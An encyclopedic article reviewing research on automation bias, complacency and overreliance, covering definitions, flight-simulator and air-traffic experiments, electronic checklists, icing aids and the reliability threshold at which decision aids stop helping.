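# Automation bias, complacency and overreliance on AI decision aids

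## What automation bias, complacency and overreliance mean

Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability (the share of cases in which its output is correct) warrants, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Overreliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, or more often than some stated benchmark justifies. Psychologists first studied these failings in pilots and industrial plant operators. Researchers now apply the same terms to doctors who read scans with software, lawyers and programmers who work with large language models (systems that generate text and code on request), and people who ask chatbots everyday questions.

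Most of these cases involve a decision aid, a system that alerts a person to a condition or recommends a judgment or action, while the person still decides. A warning light for low oil pressure and a pharmacy program that flags dangerous drug combinations both give alerts. A program that proposes a diagnosis, a route or a line of code gives recommendations. Many aids do both. An autopilot is different because it flies the aircraft itself while the pilot supervises, and much of the early research concerned machines of that sort.

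A decision aid can fail to alert its user to a problem or can recommend the wrong action, and these failures can lead to different user errors. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not point it out. For example, a driver who has stopped reading the road signs misses a motorway exit because the navigation aid did not announce it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice without checking it, or against other available evidence. The driver makes this error if the aid then gives directions into the wrong end of a one-way street and the driver turns in despite a no-entry sign. The driver may not have looked for a sign, or may have seen it and decided that the aid must be right, and an observer outside the car could not tell which.

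*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that counted both kinds of error. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and displayed the action to take. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map, which were on the same screen, never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only the omission errors have a comparison group, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

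In the same experiment, however, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 of 100, against 83.68 without it), so it helped them on balance. They also estimated its reliability at between 81 and 82 per cent, when the true figure was 94. Overestimating the aid's reliability therefore does not explain their errors, at least if the questionnaire they filled in afterwards reflects what they thought during the flight.

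### From air-safety reports to language models

In April 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect confidential hazard reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months and listed automation among the problems that needed study. In one report, from the Miami air traffic control centre, radar data processing had failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have marked the display as frozen had also failed, and the controllers' screens still looked normal. A controller who waited for the indicator before doubting the screen would have made an omission error.

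The best-known definition of complacency, which also comes from the reporting system, is self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, opens its review of complacency research, *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), with this definition. It combines a mood, a belief and a lapse of attention, none of which an investigator can observe from a report written after the event. Later writers offered substitutes. SKYbrary, a reference site on aviation safety, lists overconfidence, contentment, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness among them, and describes critics' complaint that such labels name no psychological mechanism. Whether complacency explains accidents at all is still disputed. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, had already asked in 1981 whether the term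 was of any use to air safety, and he called for experiments.

Experimenters needed a definition of complacency that they could check. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew three features from the competing definitions. A person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this has an observable effect on performance, usually a malfunction that the person misses or catches late. Self-satisfaction is no longer part of the definition. Most of the difficulty is now in the second feature, because someone has to decide how often the person should check the system. For example, a driver who glances at the temperature gauge every ten minutes is not complacent if the engine takes an hour to overheat.

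Bainbridge's influential short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, where a control system runs the process and an operator stands by for trouble. She argued that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated, leaving the operator to do the remaining tasks and check the machine. Checking the machine is close to impossible, because even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the process, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

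Her other point is that if a plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge places the fault in the design of the job, whereas the 1976 definition placed it in the operator's state of mind. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies her argument to systems that write text and code. It argues that the user's work shifts from producing something to evaluating what the system has produced, which brings back the old problems of reduced awareness and missed errors.

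The term "automation bias" has a separate origin in the psychology of judgment. Psychologists in that field study heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer with little effort. Mosier and Skitka proposed in 1996 that people can use an automated cue as such a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. This works well when the aid is usually right, but the user goes wrong in the cases where it fails. Skitka worried that designers who introduce aids to reduce human error may create new kinds of it.

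In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley brought the two lines of work under one scheme, which distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which they said can result in monitoring failures and biased decisions. These correspond roughly to complacency and automation bias. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Later writers call this underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring an aid's output when it is right. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effects on the people who work with it.

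False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the condition is rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 cases, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of real faults but also sounds in 1 per cent of normal cases. Over 10,000 cases the alarm will sound about 101 times, and 100 of those alarms will be false. Billings and colleagues printed an airline pilot's account of distrust in a warning system. His flaps stuck on an approach to San Francisco, so he steepened the descent on purpose. The ground proximity warning sounded a command to pull up, but he landed. He wrote that several different conditions set off the same command, that a few malfunctions are enough to make a pilot doubt the system, and that pilots did not pull up at once when they heard it.

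"Overreliance" stayed in use after the rest of that scheme did not, and it became the usual term in machine learning research. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, say it commonly means either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when one should not. They stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A person may rely on a system they half distrust because it saves time. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it, despite having the expertise to do otherwise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses stricter definitions, in which people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance then requires them to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly.

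By 2026, these terms also covered machines that use tools. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies them to language models that use a scanning program to look for security flaws in software. The paper tests whether the models rely too much on the scanner's assurances, and whether remedies designed for people, such as committing to an answer before seeing the advice, also work on models.

### Where the terms overlap and where they part

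Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. The missed motorway exit shows why the two are hard to separate. One researcher could call the driver complacent because the driver stopped watching the signs after the aid had worked well for an hour. Another could call it automation bias because the driver took the absence of an announcement as evidence that no exit was near. Both descriptions fit everything an observer could record. The one-way street example fits automation bias far better because the driver acted on a recommendation.

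Overreliance also differs from automation bias because most definitions of it refer to the outcome. A clerk who copies 100 answers from an aid that is right 95 times has shown automation bias in all 100 cases but, if overreliance means accepting wrong answers, has over-relied in five. A radiologist who examines a scan carefully, weighs the software's wrong reading against it and still accepts the reading has over-relied without any automation bias. Whether copying every answer was a bad policy for the clerk depends on a benchmark, such as how well the clerk would have done alone.

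Writers often ignore these differences. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) treats "overreliance" as another name for automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes complacency as a tendency to rely on automated advice, which leaves out monitoring, the core of the original idea. Usage can shift even within a single paper. Ibrahim and colleagues had language models sort 1,339 reported AI incidents, and counted as overreliance any case in which people relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. That criterion concerns what people did before the outcome, and is closer to automation bias than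 to the definition in the paper's introduction. A reader who wants to compare two findings therefore has to check what the researchers counted as well as which term they used.

Researchers measured different things largely because they studied different groups of people. Research on complacency grew out of the supervision of automatic systems. Participants typically carry out one or more tasks by hand while a machine handles another, and the researcher records how many of the machine's failures they detect and how quickly. Automation bias came from research on people who receive advice. Participants make a decision using an aid that may be wrong and another source to check it against, such as Skitka's gauges. The researcher counts how often they follow wrong recommendations and miss events the aid failed to announce. Studies of machine learning and language models mostly keep the advice but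 drop the continuous task. Participants work through a series of separate questions, and the score is often the share of the aid's wrong answers they accept.

These scores do not share a scale, so a rate of detected engine failures cannot be compared with a rate of accepted misdiagnoses, even when both papers have "automation bias" in the title. Scores based only on final answers also don't show how the person reached them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to most current work on chatbots. Someone who carefully checked a false answer and found it convincing gets the same score as someone who pasted it in unread.

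## How reliable automation reduces monitoring

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments that they considered the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Wiener had called for experiments on complacency twelve years earlier. Forty people took part, in four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulation. In the main experiment, they tracked a target and managed the fuel supply by hand, while an automated monitor detected and corrected engine malfunctions shown on a set of gauges. The monitor sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participant then had to notice the abnormal gauge and correct the fault. The researchers counted how often participants did so.

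For some participants the engine monitor's reliability never changed. It caught about 88 per cent of malfunctions throughout, or only a little over half of them throughout. For the others it alternated between the low and the high level every ten minutes. (Reliability here means the share of malfunctions caught, so false alarms do not enter into it.)

Participants whose automated monitor had constant reliability detected 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose monitor varied in reliability detected 82 per cent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every failure with either kind of monitor. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and participants with three tasks missed failures because they were attending to the other two.

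High reliability alone cannot explain this, because the constant condition included people whose monitor missed nearly half of all malfunctions. The usual explanation is that when a machine behaves the same way for 20 minutes, its user forms a settled idea of how often to check it, and seldom checks if other work is pressing. When the failure rate keeps changing, that idea soon becomes outdated. The detection scores fit this account but do not prove it, since each switch to low reliability also brought a burst of failures, which may itself have prompted people to check. Parasuraman and Riley later listed workload, reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how people monitor automation.

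A reliable monitor can still be worth having even if its users detect few of the malfunctions it misses. Suppose 100 malfunctions occur, and people in both constant groups catch 33 per cent of those their monitor misses. A constant monitor that catches 88 leaves 12, of which the person catches four, so eight go unnoticed. A constant monitor that catches 50 leaves about 33 unnoticed. A varying monitor that catches 70 on average leaves 30, but its more alert user catches about 25 of them, so only about five go unnoticed. On these assumptions, the user's alertness made up for the varying monitor catching far fewer malfunctions than the better constant one.

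Designers can interrupt the operator's routine without making the automation's reliability fluctuate. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested schemes that reassign a task between person and machine during the session. One scheme used a model to predict when the operator would need the change, and another responded to the operator's measured performance. Both improved monitoring. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator as well established, but says psychological theory has not kept up with the evidence. It presents a computational model of the operator intended to fill that gap.

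### Rare failures and where people look

The engine monitor in these sessions failed repeatedly, whereas a system in service may run for months without a fault. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a study in 1996 in which the automation failed only once per session, either early or late. People with several tasks often missed the failure, especially when it came late. Watching for a rare failure is closer to the job Bainbridge described. The result also rules out the idea that people in the 1993 experiment had merely grown tired of correcting the monitor's mistakes.

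Both studies used simplified tasks, and professionals might have better habits. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share decisions about keeping aircraft apart. An aid predicted conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and their mental workload fell. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than with no aid.

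The eye-movement records from that study help explain the misses. Controllers looked at the radar display less when they missed the conflict than when they detected it. The radar held the information they needed, so looking at it less fits Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency. However, the controllers were not assigned to look more or less, so those who looked less may have been busier at that moment. The comparison also covers only one conflict.

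Moving a display into people's line of sight doesn't ensure that they notice failures. Duley and colleagues put the monitored information where participants were already looking for the tracking task, but participants still missed failures because their attention was elsewhere. An eye-tracker can therefore show that someone failed to look, but not that someone who looked took in the information.

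This limits what a researcher can conclude when a person accepts wrong advice. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes a simulation in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while a route-planning program suggested route changes. The researchers recorded eye movements to try to distinguish participants who accepted a bad route without checking it from those who had misread the evidence. If a participant looked at the relevant evidence for a long time before accepting a bad route, that counts against the simplest form of complacency, but Duley's result means it is not conclusive.

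### How reliable an aid has to be

People monitor a steady aid less well, but an aid that is often wrong causes problems of its own. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to estimate how reliable an aid must be to improve performance. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of performance with an imperfect aid and performance without one. Participants could always see the raw data and knew that the aid could err. They scored a comparison as positive if the aid helped by a statistically significant amount, negative if it did significant harm, and zero otherwise. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability, and it crossed zero at 70 per cent.

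That number has become a rule of thumb, and its margin of error often drops out when people repeat it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review prints a margin of 14 percentage points either way. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, give the 95 per cent confidence interval as 63 to 77 per cent. They also redid the analysis. They dropped several studies that had no suitable comparison without an aid (the 1993 experiment and the single-failure study among them), added three others, and replaced the significance scores with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. This left 34 comparisons from 12 studies and the line

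d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

Setting d to zero gives a reliability of 65 per cent, close to the original figure. But when Rein and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data to see how much this estimate varied, the interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

There is even less evidence that poor aids harm performance. Only two of the 12 studies found performance below the unaided level, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

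The participants' tasks appear to affect performance as much as the aid's accuracy does. In one study, where participants did an artificial visual search and no other task, an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. In simulated drone flights with several tasks at once, an aid that was right 64 per cent of the time made performance worse by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. All nine negative results in the table that Rein and colleagues compiled come from simulated flights in which the measured task was not the participant's main one.

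A poor aid did harm under these conditions even though the participants had the raw data and knew about the errors, so they could have ignored the aid and done as well as people without it. They may have kept using it because checking the data themselves would have taken attention they needed for other work. If so, people keep depending on a bad aid for the same reason that they stop watching a good one. The level of reliability at which an aid stops helping should then depend on how much else the person has to do, so a single cut-off for all jobs makes little sense.

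The Federal Aviation Administration wanted a cut-off because it was considering whether to show the warnings of a program called Conflict Probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, on controllers' radar display. Controllers generally thought that the program gave too many false alerts. Most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, and the program is right every time it gives no alert about them. Its reliability was above the 39 to 72 per cent interval when a large set of these cases was counted, and below it when none were. A reliability figure for an alerting system therefore means little without a rule for counting the uneventful cases.

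### The first failure

After a run of correct outputs, the next error should be especially hard to catch, because the user has had no reason to expect it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk to NASA, attributed this first-failure effect to people being out of the loop, and described three ways they then fail. They may not notice that something is wrong, which is the only one of the three failures that complacency explains. They may notice but not understand the problem, since people remember and follow events less well when they did not cause them. Or they may understand it but have lost the manual skill to deal with it.

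The evidence for the effect is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey found experiments in which people handled the first failure much worse than later ones, and others in which they did not. Part of the difficulty is that each participant can have only one first failure, so a study with 20 people has 20 observations of it, and ordinary differences between people can hide even a large effect. The 1993 results also show that surprise is not necessary. Those participants met failure after failure in every session and, if their monitor was constant, still missed two-thirds of them. (Whether deliberate exposure to failures protects people is a question about training.)

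After a long correct run, a decision aid can first fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) is one of the few studies to compare the two in the same task, treating wrong advice as a test of automation bias and missing advice as a test of complacency. One would expect wrong advice to be more dangerous, because a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one, while users who are used to receiving a recommendation can see when it is missing and know they have work to do.

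The same reasoning does not apply to alarms, because an alarm is silent both when it misses a fault and when there is no fault. Wickens and colleagues noted that earlier research on alerting systems had nevertheless found false alarms more troublesome than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* instead found that a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task. The paper concludes that systems prone to misses are harmful enough to justify more false alarms. The disagreement may be partly about how often each error does harm, since every false alarm does a little, while a miss does none until the missed fault matters.

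Rovira and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice in a simulated battlefield task in which participants had to match friendly units to enemy targets. Participants chose correctly 89 per cent of the time without an aid, but 70 per cent of the time when an aid gave them wrong advice. Accuracy fell more with an aid that recommended a decision than with one that only organised the information, at least when the aid was usually right.

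### When the machine does more of the work

That difference between organising information and recommending a decision is part of a broader idea, the degree of automation. Wickens illustrated it with collision warnings in a cockpit. A display can show all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. It can go further and offer the pilot a choice between climbing and turning left, or just command a climb. Each step takes over more of the pilot's thinking. His lumberjack analogy, that the higher the tree, the harder it falls, means that more automation should help more when it works and do more harm when it fails.

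He and his colleagues tested this with a simulated robotic arm of the kind NASA uses in space. Steering the arm is hard because the operator has to combine views from three cameras. Some participants steered by hand, some had a guidance line that showed the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. They practised for several hours and completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. The warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed.

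While the automation worked, the guidance line improved speed and accuracy over manual control, and the autopilot improved them further. When the automation failed, the autopilot group did worst. The performance of the guidance-line group suffered very little, although the line had given them most of the benefit of automation. They were still steering, so they had to keep watching the arm even when the line was wrong.

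Wickens explains the autopilot group's failures largely by where they looked, and predicts them with a model of visual scanning. In the model, people are more likely to look at a display if it is conspicuous, if they often expect something to happen there and if the task matters, and less likely if moving their eyes to it takes more effort. After a long run of correct operation, people expect fewer events, so they look less often even if they still think the task is important. He reports that the model accurately predicted how much performance suffered when the automation failed. It would also explain why participants in the 1993 study neglected the gauges, without assuming that they had become self-satisfied.

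One robotic-arm study with one contrived failure was not enough to establish the general claim. Wickens also worked on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely to appear when a system went from helping people interpret a situation to helping them choose an action, the same step that mattered in Rovira's study. People's awareness of the situation also declined with more automation. Wickens described this decline as weak but statistically significant, and he warned that the correlation does not show that lost awareness caused the failures.

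If lost awareness is the cause, however, a designer should be able to restore it without giving up the automation. Wickens described an experiment in which Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues tried this with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended manoeuvres to resolve conflicts and worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic. Then it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants also had a vertical display, which showed the altitudes of the aircraft and the effect of the recommended manoeuvre. Those without the display resolved far fewer conflicts when the aid first failed. The display prevented much of that loss and slightly improved performance when the aid was right.

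Wickens called such a result a "free lunch", because the usual remedy, less automation, also gives up some of the benefit. But a flat radar picture gives a poor view of vertical conflicts, so some participants without the vertical display may have accepted the bad manoeuvre because they had no good way to check it, not because they were complacent. The experiment also had no condition in which a lower degree of automation failed, so it cannot show whether the display reduced the performance loss from a failure to what it would be with less automation.

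## What pilots do when cockpit automation is wrong

Airline pilots spend years learning to cross-check their instruments, which might help them catch a machine's errors more often than students do. Researchers have tested this since the early 1990s by planting faults in cockpit systems during simulated flights.

In a modern cockpit, pilots mostly check information by comparing one display with another. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, contrasts this with early flying, when pilots judged height and distance by looking out of the window. In cloud, pilots can't see outside, so they have to work out whether the engine readings, the autopilot's settings and the navigation display are consistent with one another and with that stage of the flight. Mosier argues that establishing this consistency, which she calls coherence, takes deliberate analysis, but that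 displays built from shapes and colours encourage a quick glance.

A glance can mislead because the same setting may have two meanings. On one Airbus control panel, "–33" commands a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper, in another. (Investigators believe that a crew confused the two before a crash near Strasbourg in 1992.)

### Electronic checklists

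Crews follow checklists in emergencies because no one can reliably remember every step. A paper checklist makes the crew look at each switch and gauge, while an electronic one can report the system's state for them. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two electronic versions with paper in a simulated emergency that called for an engine shutdown. Of participants with an electronic checklist, 75 per cent followed its wrong advice, while 25 per cent of those with paper went wrong. The emergency was therefore confusing even without a misleading aid, so the electronic checklist can account for only part of the 75 per cent.

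The researchers also compared crews who read the steps from a checklist with crews who performed them from memory. They concluded that memorised procedures and electronic checklists both discourage crews from gathering information, which suggests that trust in computers is not the whole explanation. Someone who follows a memorised routine has as little need to look at the engine as someone whose screen already shows its condition.

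An electronic checklist can also mislead a crew because it does not account for the wider situation. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that suffered an engine failure after leaving Singapore in 2010. Debris from the engine damaged many other systems, and the crew spent more than 90 minutes working through many alerts. The display often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. Eventually they stopped following the displayed actions, concentrated on finding out what still worked, and landed safely.

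Ignoring a checklist can be just as harmful. In 2007 an American Airlines crew saw a warning light for an open starter valve and did not consult the relevant checklist. When the engine caught fire, they interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, and the delay in steps such as shutting off the fuel contributed to further failures. The Qantas crew had a better reason to depart from the checklist, because they had seen that it was not helping. Engineers continue to automate checklists, partly because emergencies leave crews little time. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) presents one design for crews facing time pressure and competing tasks.

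### The false fire warning

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues published a study of 25 airline pilots who were used to "glass" cockpits, in which screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some flight duties. The researchers planted errors in how the automation handled an altitude, a heading and a radio frequency. No alert flagged these errors, but the pilots could see them if they checked their displays. Omission error rates were as high as 55 per cent.

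The researchers also planted a false message that an engine was on fire. The other engine indications stayed normal, so a pilot who checked them had reason to doubt the message. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

The 100 per cent figure comes from a single event in a sample of 25. It is good evidence that most similar pilots would have done the same in that simulator, but it doesn't show how often pilots obey false warnings in general. A less frightening message, or one about a system they knew to be unreliable, could have produced a very different result.

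A pilot who doubted the message might still have reasonably shut down the engine, because an airliner can fly with one engine stopped, whereas a real fire that the crew ignores may destroy the aircraft. But what the pilots did in the simulator contradicted their answers to a questionnaire afterwards, which weakens this defence. They said that a fire message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire, and that reducing the engine to idle would be safer than shutting it down.

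Their recollections may explain part of the difference. When the pilots described their decision, 67 per cent "remembered" at least one other sign of fire that had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory. She reports that pilots used the imagined signs to justify the shutdown, and that a 2001 study found the effect again. In her view, experience can lead pilots to see what they expect, because they have learned which signs go together.

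The researchers collected these memories after the event, so the memories cannot show what the pilots believed when they acted. A pilot may have checked the panel and wrongly thought it confirmed the message, or he may have acted on the message without checking and filled in the usual signs when asked to explain. Either way, an investigator cannot rely on a pilot's sincere account of which warnings were showing, which is a problem for any research based on incident reports.

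### What the comparison without an aid adds

The 1998 study had no group of pilots flying without the automation, so it is unclear how many of the same errors the pilots would have missed without it. Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment with 80 students, some of whom worked without the aid. Those students missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, compared with 2.44 for students with the aid.

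Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Besides tracking the target, they pressed a button whenever their symbol passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered a red zone, and pressed a separate reset button if three gauges did so together. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if they did nothing. These tasks made up the 100 events. The aid was 94 per cent reliable both at announcing events and at giving instructions, but because different events tested the two functions, it handled only 88 of the 100 correctly.

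The students with the aid still scored higher in total, and the published averages show where the advantage came from:

| What the aid did | Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

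The "about 6" is the total for students without the aid minus the other scores. It is almost a perfect score because those students had no wrong instructions to follow.

With the aid, users made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed, a net gain of five. Each failure therefore did about four times as much harm as each correct output did good. If the students had behaved the same way whatever the aid's error rate, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed in about 20 per cent of cases. They would probably have checked a worse aid more often, so it might still have helped them at below 80 per cent reliability. The calculation, like the experiment, treats every event as equally important, but in an aircraft one wrong engine shutdown may matter more than many late radio calls.

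Comparisons between the rows of the table need some care because the two kinds of event were scored differently. On unannounced events any response counted, even a press of the wrong button, because the researchers wanted to know whether the student had noticed. On routine events only the correct response counted. This helps to explain why students without the aid handled 97 per cent of the unannounced events but only 82 per cent of the routine ones, although the two kinds looked the same to them. The comparison of 2.44 with 0.18 is not affected, since both groups were scored by the same rule.

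Students who had the aid did not track significantly better than those without it, although the aid did part of the work and might have freed attention for the rest. They also did not report that the experiment was easier or that they had put in less effort.

Individual students also varied widely. Among students with the aid, only one followed none of its six wrong instructions, while 23 per cent followed all of them. Those who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of –0.44). Distrust may have kept these students from following wrong instructions, but it is equally possible that students who checked the gauges caught more of the errors and so gave higher estimates. The students completed the questionnaire at the end of the session, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

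The higher total score with the aid weakens this experiment's case against cockpit aids. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the difference in performance with and without the aid should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. That follows for the 12 events where the aid failed, but removing the aid would have lowered performance on the other 88. The participants were also students earning course credit, who faced no consequences for errors. Mosier and Skitka's group ran parallel studies with students and commercial pilots partly to address this objection. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that in both samples, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

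### Icing warnings and route planning

Wrong advice does the most damage when two similar problems require nearly opposite actions. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and cause either to stall, or stop producing enough lift. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and raising the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

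In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested aids for dealing with icing with 27 pilots in a simulator. Some pilots had no aid, while others had either a status display showing where the ice was or a command display showing how to respond. Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate aids and 89 per cent with inaccurate aids.

The harm from a wrong aid was about five times the benefit from a right one (59 percentage points against 12). If pilots responded in the same way whatever the aid's overall accuracy, it would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time just to leave the number of stalls unchanged. This is close to the 80 per cent from the student experiment, but the tasks had little in common and the agreement may be a coincidence. It is well above the crossing point of 65 to 70 per cent found in pooled studies. The icing result supports the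 view that no single cut-off suits every job, because wrong actions do much more harm in some jobs than in others.

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did more harm on the command display than on the status display. They recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Rovira's battlefield experiment showed the same pattern. One explanation is that a status display shows where the ice is but leaves the pilot to choose the recovery, and while choosing, the pilot may notice that the aircraft's behaviour does not match the display.

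John McGuirl and Sarter studied the icing problem again in 2006 and did not replicate the difference between the two displays. Their 30 participants were all instructor pilots, who may be better at questioning a command, but they did not test that explanation. The case for status displays in the cockpit is therefore weaker than the 2001 experiment alone suggests.

McGuirl and Sarter mainly studied the effect of what pilots know about an aid's accuracy. They told half the pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed the other half a continuously updated display of its confidence in its current diagnosis. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Those with the updated display had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 80 per cent of the time cannot tell whether its current diagnosis is wrong. The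 updated display helped somewhat with this, but only because the aid's confidence bore some relation to its accuracy.

An aid can also influence a decision that has no single correct answer. In 1994 Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights with a computer's help. In one version of the program, pilots sketched alternative routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, the computer also proposed a route without being asked. In one problem, a weakness in the program's model of the situation led it to propose a poor route. Pilots who saw the proposal chose that route more often than pilots who had to sketch their own.

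These pilots were not responding to an alarm and could compare as many routes as they liked. The computer proposed an acceptable-looking route before they had explored the problem, and this apparently affected how they explored it. Removing the proposal is not a complete remedy, because a pilot who plans by hand may overlook a good route that the computer would have found.

### Conflicting instruments and unnoticed changes

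Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots diagnosed faults from cockpit information that was sometimes inconsistent. When it was, they took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. But under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Time pressure did more harm when the information conflicted, which is when a thorough search is most useful.

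This suggests that much depends on whether the pilot notices that the readings conflict with the message. In the false-fire scenario, the evidence against the message was a set of normal readings, which are easy to miss. A red reading that contradicted a reassuring message would be easier to notice. Designers could therefore do more than tell pilots to verify warnings, for instance by displaying the relevant readings next to each one.

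Changes in the autopilot's mode are easy to miss for a similar reason. If air traffic control assigns a different runway late in a flight, the pilots have to reprogram the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. While they do so, the autopilot can change its descent mode without their noticing. AeroSafety World (2010) reported a survey in which Hemant Bhana classed such lapses as "distraction complacency" and asked pilots at a US airline how often they had them. Such a survey can show that pilots recognise the problem, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens, because pilots can report only the mode changes they eventually discovered.

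NASA's Stephen Casner told Inside Science that automation meant to make flying easier can make it harder near an airport, because traffic forces pilots to program and reprogram the computer. In the study he was discussing, researchers introduced simple failures of the airspeed, altitude and heading instruments to see how pilots dealt with them.

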